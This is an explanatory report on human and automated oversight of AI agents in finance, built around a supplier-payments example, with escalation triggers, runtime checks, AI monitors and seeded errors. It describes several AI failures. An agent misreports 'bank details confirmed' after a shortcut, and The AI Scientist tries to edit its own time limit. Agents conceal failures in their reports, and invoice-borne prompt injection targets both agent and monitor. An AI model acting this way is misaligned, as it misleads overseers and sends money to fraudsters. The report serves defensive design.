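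A good plan can also lead to a bad action. Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks an agent to do and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". The agent may misunderstand the goal when it writes the plan, or depart from the plan when it encounters an error or lacks information.

In the payments example, the goal is to pay the day's valid invoices. The agent plans to match each invoice to an order, confirm the supplier's bank details and send the money. The reviewer rightly approves this plan. Halfway through the batch, the supplier database stops responding, so the agent uses the bank details printed on each invoice instead. One of the invoices is from a fraudster and lists the fraudster's own account number. The agent's summary reads "bank details confirmed", and the reviewer has no reason to doubt it.

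The reviewer could not have caught the error by reading the summary more carefully, because the summary didn't show where the agent had found the account number. This differs from approval fatigue, in which the evidence is on the screen but reviewers have stopped reading it.

Agents do take such shortcuts. Passi and Singh recount a test of The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. The testers had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster, as it should have. Someone who saw only the finished results would not have known that it had tried this.

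In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, a team gave coding agents repeatable research tasks, then examined their outputs and logs. The agents sometimes appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The reviewers were specialists whose whole purpose was to find out how the agents had worked, and they had time to do it, whereas the payments reviewer has less than half a minute.

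The fieldwork can show how such failures happen but not how often, and paying invoices is a narrower job for an agent than doing biology. Even so, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that agents can give misleading accounts of their actions, including reports that conceal failures.

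A summary shows the reviewer too little of what the agent did, but a reviewer given the full record will probably go back to reading the summary. Reading the full record could take longer than preparing the payment by hand. It may include every database query, every tool the agent tried, and pages of text that the agent produced along the way, plus the messages between agents when several work together.

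### Incentives

A reviewer gets blamed for delays that turn out to be unnecessary and rarely gets credit for catching errors. When she holds a payment, the supplier rings to ask where the money is, and her manager sees the queue getting longer. Usually nobody notices a wrong payment on the day she approves it. The bank may discover it weeks later while reconciling its accounts, or not at all. Even if the bank does find the error, it may be difficult by then to tell whether a careful reviewer would have caught it.

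After the Joint Research Centre's lending and hiring experiment, 13 of the professionals took part in interviews and workshops. Gaudeul and colleagues report that these participants saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. The group was small, but the same complaint applies to the payments reviewer, who cannot learn to spot wrong payments if nobody tells her which ones she missed.

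It can be rational for a reviewer not to check, even without pressure from a manager. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* shows this with a simple model in which a recruiter decides whether a job candidate is good enough to interview. After seeing an AI system's recommendation, the recruiter believes that the candidate is good with probability *p*. She gains 1 for a correct decision and nothing for a wrong one. She can also make an effort that guarantees a correct decision but reduces her payoff by *C*, where *C* is between 0 and ½.

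If the reviewer checks, her payoff is 1 − *C*. If she doesn't, she picks the more likely answer, and her expected payoff is *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. So she checks only when *p* is between *C* and 1 − *C*, where she is unsure enough for checking to be worth the effort. A more accurate AI system moves *p* closer to 0 or 1, so she checks less often.

The same calculation applies to the payments, each of which the reviewer knows is correct with probability 0.99. She decides whether to open the invoice, and she will check it only if the effort matters less than a hundredth as much to her as the gain from a correct decision. The bank would instead weigh a few minutes of her time against a wrong payment that might cost it thousands of dollars.

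In the model, a more accurate AI system leads to worse decisions over some range of accuracy. The recruiter is always right when the system is useless, because she checks everything, and when it is perfect, even though she checks nothing. In between, she makes mistakes. This result depends on the assumption that checking always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that a more realistic model would drop that assumption, but expects the basic tension to remain.

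He tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 job applications and pick the candidates with the best mathematical ability. He scored their choices against the candidates' results in an international skills test. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, which were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, and almost always. Those with AI knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, so his main analysis covers the other 32. It leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

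| AI assistance | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20.2 seconds |
| About 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30.2 seconds |
| About 85% accurate | 74.4% | 18.8 seconds |
| Almost always right | 84.8% | 18.8 seconds |

The figures for the three AI groups add Dell’Acqua's estimate of each system's effect to the average for recruiters without AI.

Recruiters with the 85% system spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% system, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. The small difference between the 85% group and the group with no AI could easily be chance. Dell'Acqua describes recruiters with the 85% system as "falling asleep at the wheel", but it would be just as accurate to say that the weaker system made people look harder. How often recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, his other measure of effort, did not differ significantly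 between the groups.

The evidence that the better system led to worse decisions is thin. The gap between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be due to chance. A second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, showed a larger gap of borderline statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would recur if the experiment were repeated, but is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also notes that recruiters were told one system had made "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes". This wording may have affected how closely they looked.

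Collins points out that recruiters also lost accuracy by overruling the systems. The better system was right about 85% of the time by itself, but recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time. Recruiters with the almost perfect system knew that it was right in more than 99% of cases, yet they were right in only 85%. This resembles the algorithm aversion in the lending experiment. Rejecting good advice was at least as much of a problem for the recruiters as accepting bad advice.

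### When people improve on the machine

In other cases, human judgement has improved on an AI system's results. Costello, Down and Mehta ran a field experiment with lenders who used an AI model to assess borrowers. They randomly gave some lenders the power to adjust the model's recommendations, and those lenders had better credit results. Because the lenders were making real credit decisions, the finding deserves at least as much weight as one from an hour-long recruitment exercise.

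Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of many experiments helps explain the difference. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI system at the task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI system was better. Combinations also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions.

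The recruitment experiment fits this pattern, since the better AI system was more accurate than the recruiters working alone. The recruiters saw only part of each application and could not speak to the candidates. A lender, by contrast, may know things that are missing from the model's data, such as that a customer has just lost a large contract or has always paid late in August.

Dell'Acqua also found that more experienced recruiters were more inclined to depart from the AI's advice. They accounted for much of the benefit in the group with the 75% accurate system, where there were many errors to correct. With the almost perfect system, they did worse than their less experienced colleagues, who followed its advice more often.

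How much the payments reviewer adds depends largely on whether she knows something the agent doesn't. She might be able to ring the supplier about a changed account number, or remember that this supplier never sends two invoices in a month. If she only reads the same invoice and order as the agent, she is repeating its work faster and with less attention. The three people who handled the Revlon payment added nothing to one another's work because they shared the same mistaken belief.

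The average accuracy that these studies measure also leaves out how much each mistake costs the bank. Suppose the reviewer catches 5 of the 10 wrong payments but also holds 20 correct ones by mistake. She has made 25 wrong decisions, counting the 5 she missed, whereas approving everything would have produced only 10. By that measure, she has made the process much worse. But each correct payment she held may require a phone call and an apology, while each wrong payment she caught could have cost the bank the full amount of the invoice. Whether she is worth having depends on the size of those costs.

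## Which agent actions should a person have to approve?

The reviewer of supplier payments has 28.8 seconds for each one because the bank sends her all 1,000. She could check each payment far more carefully if the bank sent her only the risky ones and let the agent make the rest. But any wrong payment that the bank didn't send her would then go out unchecked, so the bank has to be good at predicting which payments are likely to be wrong.

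Suppose she catches 30% of wrong payments when she has only 28.8 seconds to review each payment. She stops 3 of the day's 10 wrong payments, and 7 go out. Now suppose the bank sends her only the riskiest 100 payments, which include 7 of the 10 wrong ones. She has 4.8 minutes for each and catches 90% of the wrong payments she sees, or 6.3 on an average day. The 0.7 she misses and the 3 she never sees still go out, so the daily average falls from 7 to 3.7.

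The catch rates of 30% and 90% are assumptions, not measurements. So is the number of errors in the selection, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Payments reviewed | Time for each | Errors among them | Assumed catch rate | Wrong payments sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 28.8 seconds | 10 | 30% | 7.0 |
| 100, well chosen | 4.8 minutes | 7 | 90% | 3.7 |
| 100, poorly chosen | 4.8 minutes | 3 | 90% | 7.3 |
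| 100, chosen at random | 4.8 minutes | 1 | 90% | 9.1 |

If the 100 payments are poorly selected, the bank catches slightly fewer errors than it did when she rushed through everything. At these catch rates, the selection must include at least 4 of the 10 errors for the bank to catch more than it did before. The table also shows the number of errors rather than the money lost. If an unreviewed payment sends $2 million to a fraudster, stopping six duplicate invoices makes little difference.

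A good selection also gives the reviewer more reason to keep looking, because seven in every 100 payments she sees are now wrong, instead of one. But she has 4.8 minutes for each payment only while the queue stays at 100 a day. If the bank keeps adding reasons to send her payments until she gets 400 a day, she has 72 seconds for each. The bank therefore has to decide how many hours of review it will pay for, and choose reasons that send her no more payments than she can check in that time.

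### Escalation triggers

An escalation trigger is a reason to send a payment to a person for approval. The FSB's final guidance calls for clear, risk-based triggers, according to CNA, but firms still have to work out what they should be. Common candidates are a high value, an irreversible action, a new payee, low confidence and a step outside the agent's task.

A value threshold is the easiest rule to apply, because the amount is already in the payment instruction. The FSB's June draft suggests human approval, or authorisation by two people, for transactions above a certain value. This limits the loss from any single unapproved transaction. But it misses errors of ordinary size, such as paying a $4,800 invoice twice, and a fraudster who guesses that the threshold is $10,000 can send an invoice for $9,900.

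JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB in July 2026, proposes setting escalation boundaries according to an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and external impact. A payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover, whereas staff can correct a wrong ledger entry. However, a reversible action can lead to an irreversible one. If an agent replaces a supplier's account number with a fraudster's, staff can change it back in seconds, but if nobody does, the next payment goes to the fraudster. A bank therefore needs to require approval for the change of account number as well as for the payment.

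The new-payee trigger deals with a fraud that gets past checks on the payer's identity. *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document, not a standard), describes "business email compromise", in which fraudsters use email to trick a company into paying them. The payer is entitled to pay and the login is genuine, so only the recipient is unusual. The draft also describes a version for AI agents, in which the fraudster plants instructions in an invoice that the agent is allowed to read. A new-payee trigger could catch both, provided the bank treats a known supplier's new account number as a new payee. It would not catch duplicate invoices or wrong amounts, because those payments go to suppliers the bank has paid before.

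A low confidence score is a useful trigger for human review when an invoice is blurred or only partly matches its order. But the agent can also give a high score to a payment that is wrong, such as one for a well-forged invoice that matches an order perfectly. The bank should at least check the scores against what happened later. If only 80% of the payments scored at 95% were correct, the agent is overconfident and the bank has set the threshold for skipping review too low.

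Requiring approval for steps outside the agent's task works only if the bank has defined the task precisely. In the earlier example, the supplier database stopped responding and the agent took account numbers from the invoices instead. That step was arguably within the task if the task was to "pay valid invoices", but not if it was to "pay valid invoices using account numbers from the supplier database". A separate program should check whether a step falls outside the task, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will also misjudge what falls outside it. The requirement also doesn't catch errors in routine work such as paying invoices, because that work is part of the task.

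Some actions should be blocked without going to a reviewer. JPMorganChase's boundaries include actions that a firm prohibits outright. An agent that pays suppliers has no reason to raise its own payment limit, so blocking the attempt is safer than asking a busy reviewer, who might approve it.

Triggers can also change the form of oversight. The FSB's draft mentions switching between forms in response to performance measures or users' requests. If the bank found twice as many wrong payments as usual when it reconciled its accounts, it could require approval for every payment until it knew why. It would then have to slow the agent down or add reviewers. Otherwise, the first reviewer would again have only 28.8 seconds per payment.

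### Why limits must count totals

A trigger that checks each payment separately can miss harm that builds up over many. An agent could send 50 payments of $9,000 to the same account in a day, or $450,000 in all, without crossing a $10,000 per-payment threshold. The damage from Knight Capital's router likewise built up over millions of trades. *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI*, a web page accompanying a paper on governing agents in finance, identifies the agent's whole sequence of steps as the main concern.

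The bank therefore needs limits on totals, such as the amount the agent can pay in a day, the amount it can send to any one account, and the number of supplier records it can change. It also needs to count payments per invoice, because if the payment system is slow to confirm a payment, the agent may assume it failed and send it again. JPMorganChase says firms should assess an agent's ability to avoid "repeated or compounding retries".

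These totals have to cover all the bank's agents together. If five agents can each send $100,000 a day to the same account, that account can receive $500,000 a day.

A limit on an account's daily total can stop a genuine payment after letting fraudulent ones through. Suppose the first 11 payments to an account are fraudulent and the twelfth, which is genuine, takes the account over its limit. A reviewer who sees only the twelfth will rightly approve it and miss the fraud. The reviewer needs to see all 12, and the bank may need to delay sending payments that count toward the limit so that it can still cancel the earlier ones.

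### The SAFR framework

A bank can enforce triggers and limits with a runtime check, which automatically tests a proposed action against set limits just before the agent carries it out. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework for such checks, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), on 3 July 2026. MAS developed it with financial institutions and financial technology firms. According to FinTech Global's *MAS moves to rein in autonomous AI agents in finance* (2026), the framework responds to agents taking on autonomous work at a pace that makes hands-on human oversight impractical.

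Fintech News Singapore describes four main components: agent identity, a controls repository, a "disposition engine" and an audit log. For the supplier-payments agent, they would work roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes paying $4,800 to a supplier. Nothing has reached the payment system yet.
2. SAFR checks which agent is making the proposal and whether the bank has given it authority to make such a payment.
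3. It retrieves the relevant rules from the controls repository. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, these can come from the firm's policies, regulations, product rules and users' own instructions.
4. The disposition engine tests the payment against those rules. It can reject the payment, send it to a person, let it go ahead automatically, or let it go ahead but flag it for monitoring.
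5. The audit log records the proposed payment, the rules applied and the outcome. The log is append-only, so nobody can quietly rewrite an earlier entry.

If the supplier's account number changed yesterday, a new-payee rule in the repository would send the payment to the reviewer. Without that rule, the payment may go through even though every part of SAFR has worked correctly, so the bank still has to write good rules for the framework to enforce. Flagging is also weak protection for payments, because the money may be gone by the time someone looks at the flag.

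Firms can install SAFR in two ways. They can build the agent so that it produces a governance record before each action, or they can add a gateway that intercepts requests between an existing agent and the systems it uses. With a gateway, the firm relies less on the agent to report its own actions. But the gateway intercepts only the requests that pass through it, so the firm must make sure the agent has no other route to those systems. It may also be hard to tell from a request why the agent made it. A payment instruction looks much the same whether the account number came from the supplier database or a forged invoice, so the gateway may miss the difference unless it has a rule to check the number against the database.

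SAFR is an industry proposal. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not indicate what future guidance will require. Fintech News Singapore calls it a reference model that firms can adapt to their own systems.

Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore have given examples of its use. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) divides the uses into three areas. In payments and treasury, agents carry out routine transactions within set mandates. In wealth management, they review documents and write structured assessments. In client engagement, they produce insights about clients and draft materials within approved limits on content.

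The results reported from these trials are qualitative. Rahmat Lim & Partners mentions greater efficiency, less operational friction, and faster and more consistent compliance reviews. These benefits are plausible, but a bank can't learn from them how many wrong actions the checks stopped, how many correct ones they delayed, or how many cases went to a reviewer. Those figures matter most for the payments examples, because an error in a draft can wait for a person to correct it. More evidence may come from a new Future of Finance Institute, which will support further pilots and experiments.

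### Preset limits and kill switches

Some actions have to happen too quickly for a person to approve each one. If an agent places hedging orders as prices move, the price may have changed by the time a trader has read the first order. The trader has to set limits beforehand on what the agent may do, and must be able to stop it once it is trading.

Rules for algorithmic trading already work this way. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that reject orders above preset price or size limits, orders that appear to be duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the broker over a total credit or capital limit. European Union rules that took effect in 2018 require trading firms to set maximum order values and to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. The EU rules also require a limit on how many times a trading strategy can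 run before the system shuts off, after which a designated member of staff must turn it back on.

A limit only helps if it can block an order. Knight Capital had a $2 million account limit that couldn't block orders. Citigroup had a $4 billion limit that could, but used it in New York and not in London.

Knight also shows why a firm should not rely on a person to press the kill switch. It lost an average of more than $10 million for each minute the router ran, so five minutes of discussion about what to disconnect would have cost about $50 million. A safer system stops automatically when it reaches a limit and lets a person decide whether to restart it. That person can take time to decide because the losses from new orders have stopped.

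Stopping an agent is harder than cancelling orders. Suppose the bank switches off its payments agent after the agent has sent a payment but before it has marked the invoice as paid. The employee who takes over sees an unpaid invoice and pays it again. JPMorganChase therefore recommends that agents be able, where appropriate, to return to a known safe state or hand their work to a person or another process. It also wants firms to be able to revoke an agent's access, which doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction to stop.

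A firm can also reduce an agent's autonomy in steps. The bank might first lower the agent's payment limit to $1,000, then require approval for every action, and switch the agent off only if the errors continued. This would avoid stopping all the day's payments because of a problem with one supplier.

Preset limits work best for things that are easy to measure, such as the price and quantity of an order. A bank can also limit how many emails an agent sends to customers, but a person or another system has to read an email to judge whether it is misleading.

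### AI systems that monitor agents

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the FSB's June draft suggests monitoring an agent's intermediate steps may require another AI agent. An AI monitor could read the full record of the agent's work, which a person rarely has time to do, and its checks wouldn't become less careful after hundreds of payments. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings together securities regulators, reported in May 2026 that some of its members were trying out AI that assesses other AI systems, or "AI as a judge".

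But the monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose it catches 80% of the agent's errors when the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, so it stops 8 of the 10 wrong payments. Now suppose 6 of the 10 come from a type of forged invoice that fools both systems. The monitor catches none of those 6 and 80% of the other 4, so on average 6.8 wrong payments go out. These rates are invented, but they show how a monitor that seems excellent could do little better than the hurried reviewer, who let 7 through.

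Attackers make this worse because they can look for weaknesses the two systems share. Instructions hidden in an invoice could tell the agent to pay it and the monitor to approve it.

One response is to give the monitor different information. In its advice on testing AI performance, the FSB's draft notes that comparing two systems is most useful when they use different data or methods. The same reasoning applies to monitoring. The forgery won't affect a monitor that ignores the invoice and compares the account number with the supplier database. A simple rule can make that comparison without AI. AI is more useful for questions that need judgement, such as whether a series of emails supports a change of account.

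Using another company's model as the monitor may also help, but perhaps less than it seems. The Asian Banker reports the FSB's warning that financial firms rely on a few providers of AI models, which could lead them to behave alike in a downturn. This concentration also makes it harder for a bank to find an independent monitor, because two products from different suppliers may run on the same model.

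Another reply is that people also make the same errors as each other, as the Revlon payment showed. It is fair to compare the monitor with the reviewer the bank could realistically have, not with a perfect one. A monitor that catches errors she would miss is worth having even if it misses some she would catch, and the bank can use both.

The monitor's false alarms would still take up her time. If it flagged 5% of the 990 correct payments and 8 of the wrong ones, she would have about 58 payments to review and more than 8 minutes for each. If it flagged 20% of the correct ones instead, she would have 206 to review and about 2.3 minutes for each. A bank that judges a monitor only by how many errors it catches could still overload its reviewer.

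### What JPMorgan Chase and the industry want

In its response to the FSB, JPMorgan Chase calls a human in the loop an important safeguard, particularly for irreversible or high-impact actions. But it says human review may have practical limits when firms use agents, especially several together, and recommends adding preventive controls, runtime checks and automatic escalation. For lower-risk systems, it suggests occasional spot checks may be enough. It also recommends checking reviewers' patterns of approvals and overrides for signs of rubber-stamping.

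JPMorganChase has practical experience, but its recommendations are not evidence that the controls work. The bank is still building the framework it describes, and it acknowledges that many practices for governing agents are new and unevenly adopted. The Asian Banker reports that Derek Waldron, the bank's chief analytics officer, has spoken of plans to deploy agents in 2026 that run for hours, but has also said that longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

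The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) represents large financial firms through trade associations in Europe, Asia and the United States. GFMA (2026) asks the Financial Stability Board to avoid language that could require human oversight in every case. It argues that for lower-risk uses, automated controls, alerts, independent testing and comparisons with other models may be more sustainable than manual reviews that add no value. It also wants authorities to judge human oversight by whether it works in practice rather than by whether a review step formally exists.

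This is a good test, but firms should have to apply it to the automated controls too. If a bank replaces a reviewer with a monitor because the reviewer catches only 30% of errors, it should know what percentage the monitor catches.

The FSB's final guidance is compatible with much of this. Neither JPMorgan Chase nor the GFMA opposes its call for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses. The harder question is who decides which uses are higher-risk. The GFMA says firms are best placed to develop their own ways of assessing a use's importance. Firms do know their own systems best, but they also save money each time they decide that a use doesn't need a reviewer. A bank could call its supplier payments low-risk because most of them are small, and an agent could then send 50 of them to a fraudster without anyone checking.

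## How can a review be made to catch errors, and how would a firm know?

If the bank sends its reviewer only the 100 riskiest payments, she has 4.8 minutes for each. The 90% catch rate at that pace was an assumption, and she could easily spend the time rereading the agent's summary. The bank can change the review so that she has to look at the evidence before she approves a payment. But such changes take time and experiments on them have had mixed results, so the bank also needs to measure how many errors she catches.

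### Recording a judgement first

The bank can hide the agent's proposal until the reviewer has read the order and the correspondence and typed in the amount the bank owes and the account it should go to. In the earlier example of a $4,080 order invoiced at $4,800, she would type $4,080, and the screen would show that her figure differs from the agent's.

Researchers call designs like this cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to take a "diagnostic time-out" or name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested them on people making decisions with AI. The designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations of its advice did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

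Later results have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites a test with 373 participants who made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. AI recommendations biased the decisions, and three kinds of forcing failed to reduce that bias. They failed particularly with participants low in "need for cognition", who get little enjoyment from thinking hard, and a bank probably employs some reviewers like them.

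Unlike those participants, the payments reviewer can settle a disagreement with the AI by checking the order, which states the amount. Nobody can look up how likely a patient is to become violent, so someone whose estimate differs from the AI's cannot easily tell which is better. Recording an answer first will therefore probably work better for amounts and account numbers than for judgements such as whether to lend.

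It would not have prevented Citibank's Revlon payment, because all three people would have recorded the same wrong settings. It might well have stopped the $81 trillion credit, since a second employee who had to type the amount from scratch would have typed $280.

If a reviewer takes two minutes to read the order and type an answer, all 1,000 payments take more than 33 hours. The 100 risky ones take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which leaves 2.8 minutes per payment in an eight-hour day to investigate anything that doesn't match.

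### Source evidence instead of a summary

When the supplier database stopped responding, the agent took account numbers from the invoices and still reported "bank details confirmed". A better screen would show the account number on the invoice next to the one in the database, and show where the agent got the number it used. The bank should identify that source from the log of the agent's tool calls, because an agent that has taken a shortcut may describe it wrongly.

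Asking the agent for an explanation is a poor substitute. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, even incorrect ones. In five other studies, with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This fits Dell'Acqua's model, in which a reviewer checks only if the effort is small compared with what she stands to gain. She can compare two account numbers in seconds, but a paragraph on why a supplier is trustworthy takes longer to read and gives her nothing to compare it with.

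It is less clear how much of the agent's work the screen should show. In another study that *AI Watchdog* cites, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the complete solution. The complete solution could fit in a few lines for a supplier payment, but a loan assessment could run to hundreds of steps, and few reviewers would read them all. Dividing the work into parts may help. Users of an AI data-analysis system were better at verifying and steering its work when it broke the task into subgoals and assumptions that they could edit.

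Passi and Singh also favour selective displays, with cues chosen to suit the task and the user. But whoever chooses the cues also decides which errors the reviewer can see. If the screen leaves out earlier payments to the supplier, she can't spot a duplicate invoice, however carefully she reads the rest. The bank can reduce this risk by designing the screen around errors it has found before and letting her open the full record.

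APRA (2026), Australia's prudential regulator, examined AI use at a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025. It found that boards also relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries, without enough scrutiny of risks such as unpredictable model behaviour.

### Written reasons for agreeing

If the screen requires a reason only when a reviewer rejects a payment, approving is less work, which may tempt a tired reviewer to approve. Requiring a reason for both decisions removes that difference in effort and may also make her think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes earlier evidence that people relied less on AI when they had to consider explicitly why its suggestion might be wrong.

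But the reviewer could give "checked, all fine" as her reason for every payment. A more specific question, such as which document confirms the account number, is harder to answer without looking, although she may eventually type "supplier database" out of habit. The bank can search for reasons that repeat word for word, but that won't catch a reviewer who asks a chatbot to write a different one each time.

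Writing reasons for 990 correct payments, at 20 seconds each, would take a reviewer five and a half hours of an eight-hour day. Writing them for the 100 risky payments would take about half an hour, which is a reasonable use of time if the reasons help catch errors. Passi and Singh argue that oversight needs deliberate points of friction like this one, but that it is hard to decide where to put them without overwhelming the user.

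### Workload caps and rewards

Capping the number of payments each reviewer handles limits both haste and fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. But most testers of Anthropic's coding agent let the dangerous command through even near the start of a session, so the review itself has to improve as well.

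Caps are also expensive. Giving all 1,000 payments 4.8 minutes each would take 80 hours of work a day, enough for ten reviewers. If the bank has one reviewer and caps her at 100, it must decide what happens to the 101st risky payment. If that payment goes out automatically, a fraudster can submit 100 odd-looking invoices in the morning and the one he wants paid in the afternoon. Making it wait is safer, but the bank will then pay some suppliers late.

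The FSB's June draft suggests measuring reviewers' performance in ways that reward the quality of their decisions. Under Dell'Acqua's model, the reward might have to be large, because a small bonus for catching an error will hardly change a reviewer's behaviour when errors are this rare. If a correct decision is worth 1 to her, she checks a payment only when the effort costs her less than 0.01. If the bank made stopping a wrong payment worth 10, she would check whenever the effort cost her less than 0.1.

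A large bonus tempts the reviewer to hold anything slightly unusual, so the bank would have to count the correct payments she holds as well as the wrong ones she stops. Rewards may also do little for people who don't know which of their decisions were good. The Joint Research Centre paid participants in its lending experiment according to their results, and most still passed up money by rejecting good advice.

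### When a second reviewer helps

Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of wrong payments. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches 70% of the 30% that the first missed, which is another 21%, so together they catch 91%. If the second copies the first's decisions, together they still catch only 70%.

Most pairs will be somewhere in between, because some wrong payments are harder to spot than others. If the first reviewer missed a payment because the forged invoice was convincing, the second will probably miss it too. If the second catches only a fifth of the errors the first missed, doubling the review staff raises the share of errors caught from 70% to 76%.

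The most important measure is therefore the share of the first reviewer's missed errors that the second reviewer catches. The bank can raise it by hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second and by giving the second reviewer different information. For example, one might compare the invoice with the order while the other checks the account number against the supplier database and calls the supplier if the number has changed. Someone who works for the first reviewer is a bad choice for the second review, since she may hesitate to contradict him.

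Adding a second reviewer can also make both reviewers less careful, because each expects the other to catch what they miss. If both catch rates fell from 70% to 45%, the pair would catch just under 70% of errors, about the same as one reviewer alone. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly holds 2% of the 990 correct payments and either can hold a payment, the number of correct payments held each day rises from about 20 to about 39.

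The bank should compare adding a second reviewer with giving the first more time. In the earlier example, one person with 4.8 minutes per payment catches 90% of errors. Two people with 2.4 minutes each would take the same total time, and would do better only if each still caught more than 68% and their mistakes were independent. A second reviewer therefore helps most when errors get through because someone's attention lapsed, and much less when the reviewers share a misunderstanding, as at Citibank.

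### Why the approval rate says little

A bank that wants to know whether its review works will probably look first at the approval rate, since the payment system already records it. In the payments example, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors and raises no false alarms approves 99.1% of payments. One who catches only 30% approves 99.7%. The gap is 6 payments in 1,000, and other things can easily hide it:

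| Reviewer | Wrong payments in 1,000 | Wrong payments held | Correct payments held | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% | 10 | 9 | 0 | 99.1% |
| Catches 30% | 10 | 3 | 0 | 99.7% |
| Catches 30%, after the agent gets worse | 30 | 9 | 0 | 99.1% |
| Catches nothing, holds 9 correct payments | 10 | 0 | 9 | 99.1% |

Three of these reviewers have the same approval rate, but one lets one wrong payment through, another 10 and the third 21. Setting a target for the approval rate would be worse than having no target. If the bank told reviewers it expected them to reject about 1% of payments, they could meet the target by rejecting 10 at random.

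The FSB's June draft advises firms to investigate when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, or when overrides suggest that the agent is pervasively misaligned with what the firm wants. This is sensible as long as the firm does investigate, because a reviewer who approves 2,000 payments in a row may not be checking them, or the agent may have made no mistakes. The firm can find out which by giving the reviewer some payments it knows are wrong.

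### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that a firm places among real cases to test whether a reviewer catches it. Airports have long done this with security screeners. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns straight away whether she found or missed it. This lets the airport measure how often its screeners notice weapons, which it could not do with real weapons because so few turn up.

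Anthropic's test of its coding agent also used seeded errors. Each of the 1,053 testers got one planted dangerous command, which was enough to measure the group's blocking rate under those conditions to within about 2 percentage points. But one command per tester was too few to tell whether any particular tester was good at spotting them.

For supplier payments, the bank could take a genuine invoice, change the account number and put the altered payment in the reviewer's queue. If the reviewer approves it, a separate control must stop the money from leaving. The bank has to test that control first, because if it fails, the bank's own money will go to a made-up account. The bank also needs to keep the altered payment out of the ledger and out of any data it uses to improve the agent.

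Seeds make errors more common, which may help the reviewer stay alert. Adding 40 seeds to the same 1,000 payments raises the number of wrong ones from 10 to 50, or from 1% to nearly 5%. In Dell'Acqua's model, she would then check whenever her effort cost was below about 0.05, five times the earlier limit. Immediate feedback also addresses a complaint from the professionals in the lending experiment, who never learned whether their decisions had been right. Her catch rate with seeds may therefore overstate how well she does without them, so the bank should keep seeding after she passes.

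### How many seeds are enough

Suppose the reviewer catches all 30 of the seeds she sees in a month. At the usual 95% confidence level, this only shows that her true miss rate is below about 10%. A reviewer who misses 10% of errors has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row, and one who misses 5% has a 21% chance.

If her miss rate is *m*, the probability that she catches *n* seeds in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/*n* when *m* is small. With 30 seeds, that is 10%. To show that she misses fewer than 1%, the bank needs about 300 seeds with no misses, or about 470 with one miss.

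No bank should expect a reviewer to catch every seeded error. If a reviewer catches 21 of 30, or 70%, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 85%. If she catches 210 of 300, the range narrows to roughly 65% to 75%. When a manager ranks two reviewers by their scores on 30 seeded errors each, the difference between them may be due to chance.

At three seeds a day, a reviewer takes 100 working days to get through 300. If she spends 4.8 minutes on each, they take 24 hours, or about 3% of her working time over that period. This requires much less staff time than adding a second reviewer, but it is slow. A bank with ten reviewers could collect 300 results in ten days by pooling their scores, but the pooled score can hide a reviewer who misses many errors. If nine reviewers miss 1% of errors and the tenth misses half, the average miss rate is about 6%.

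The results also apply only to the kinds of error the bank has seeded, since a reviewer may catch every duplicate invoice and no forged ones. If the bank splits 300 seeds evenly among duplicates, wrong amounts and changed accounts, it tests each kind only 100 times and doesn't test forgeries at all.

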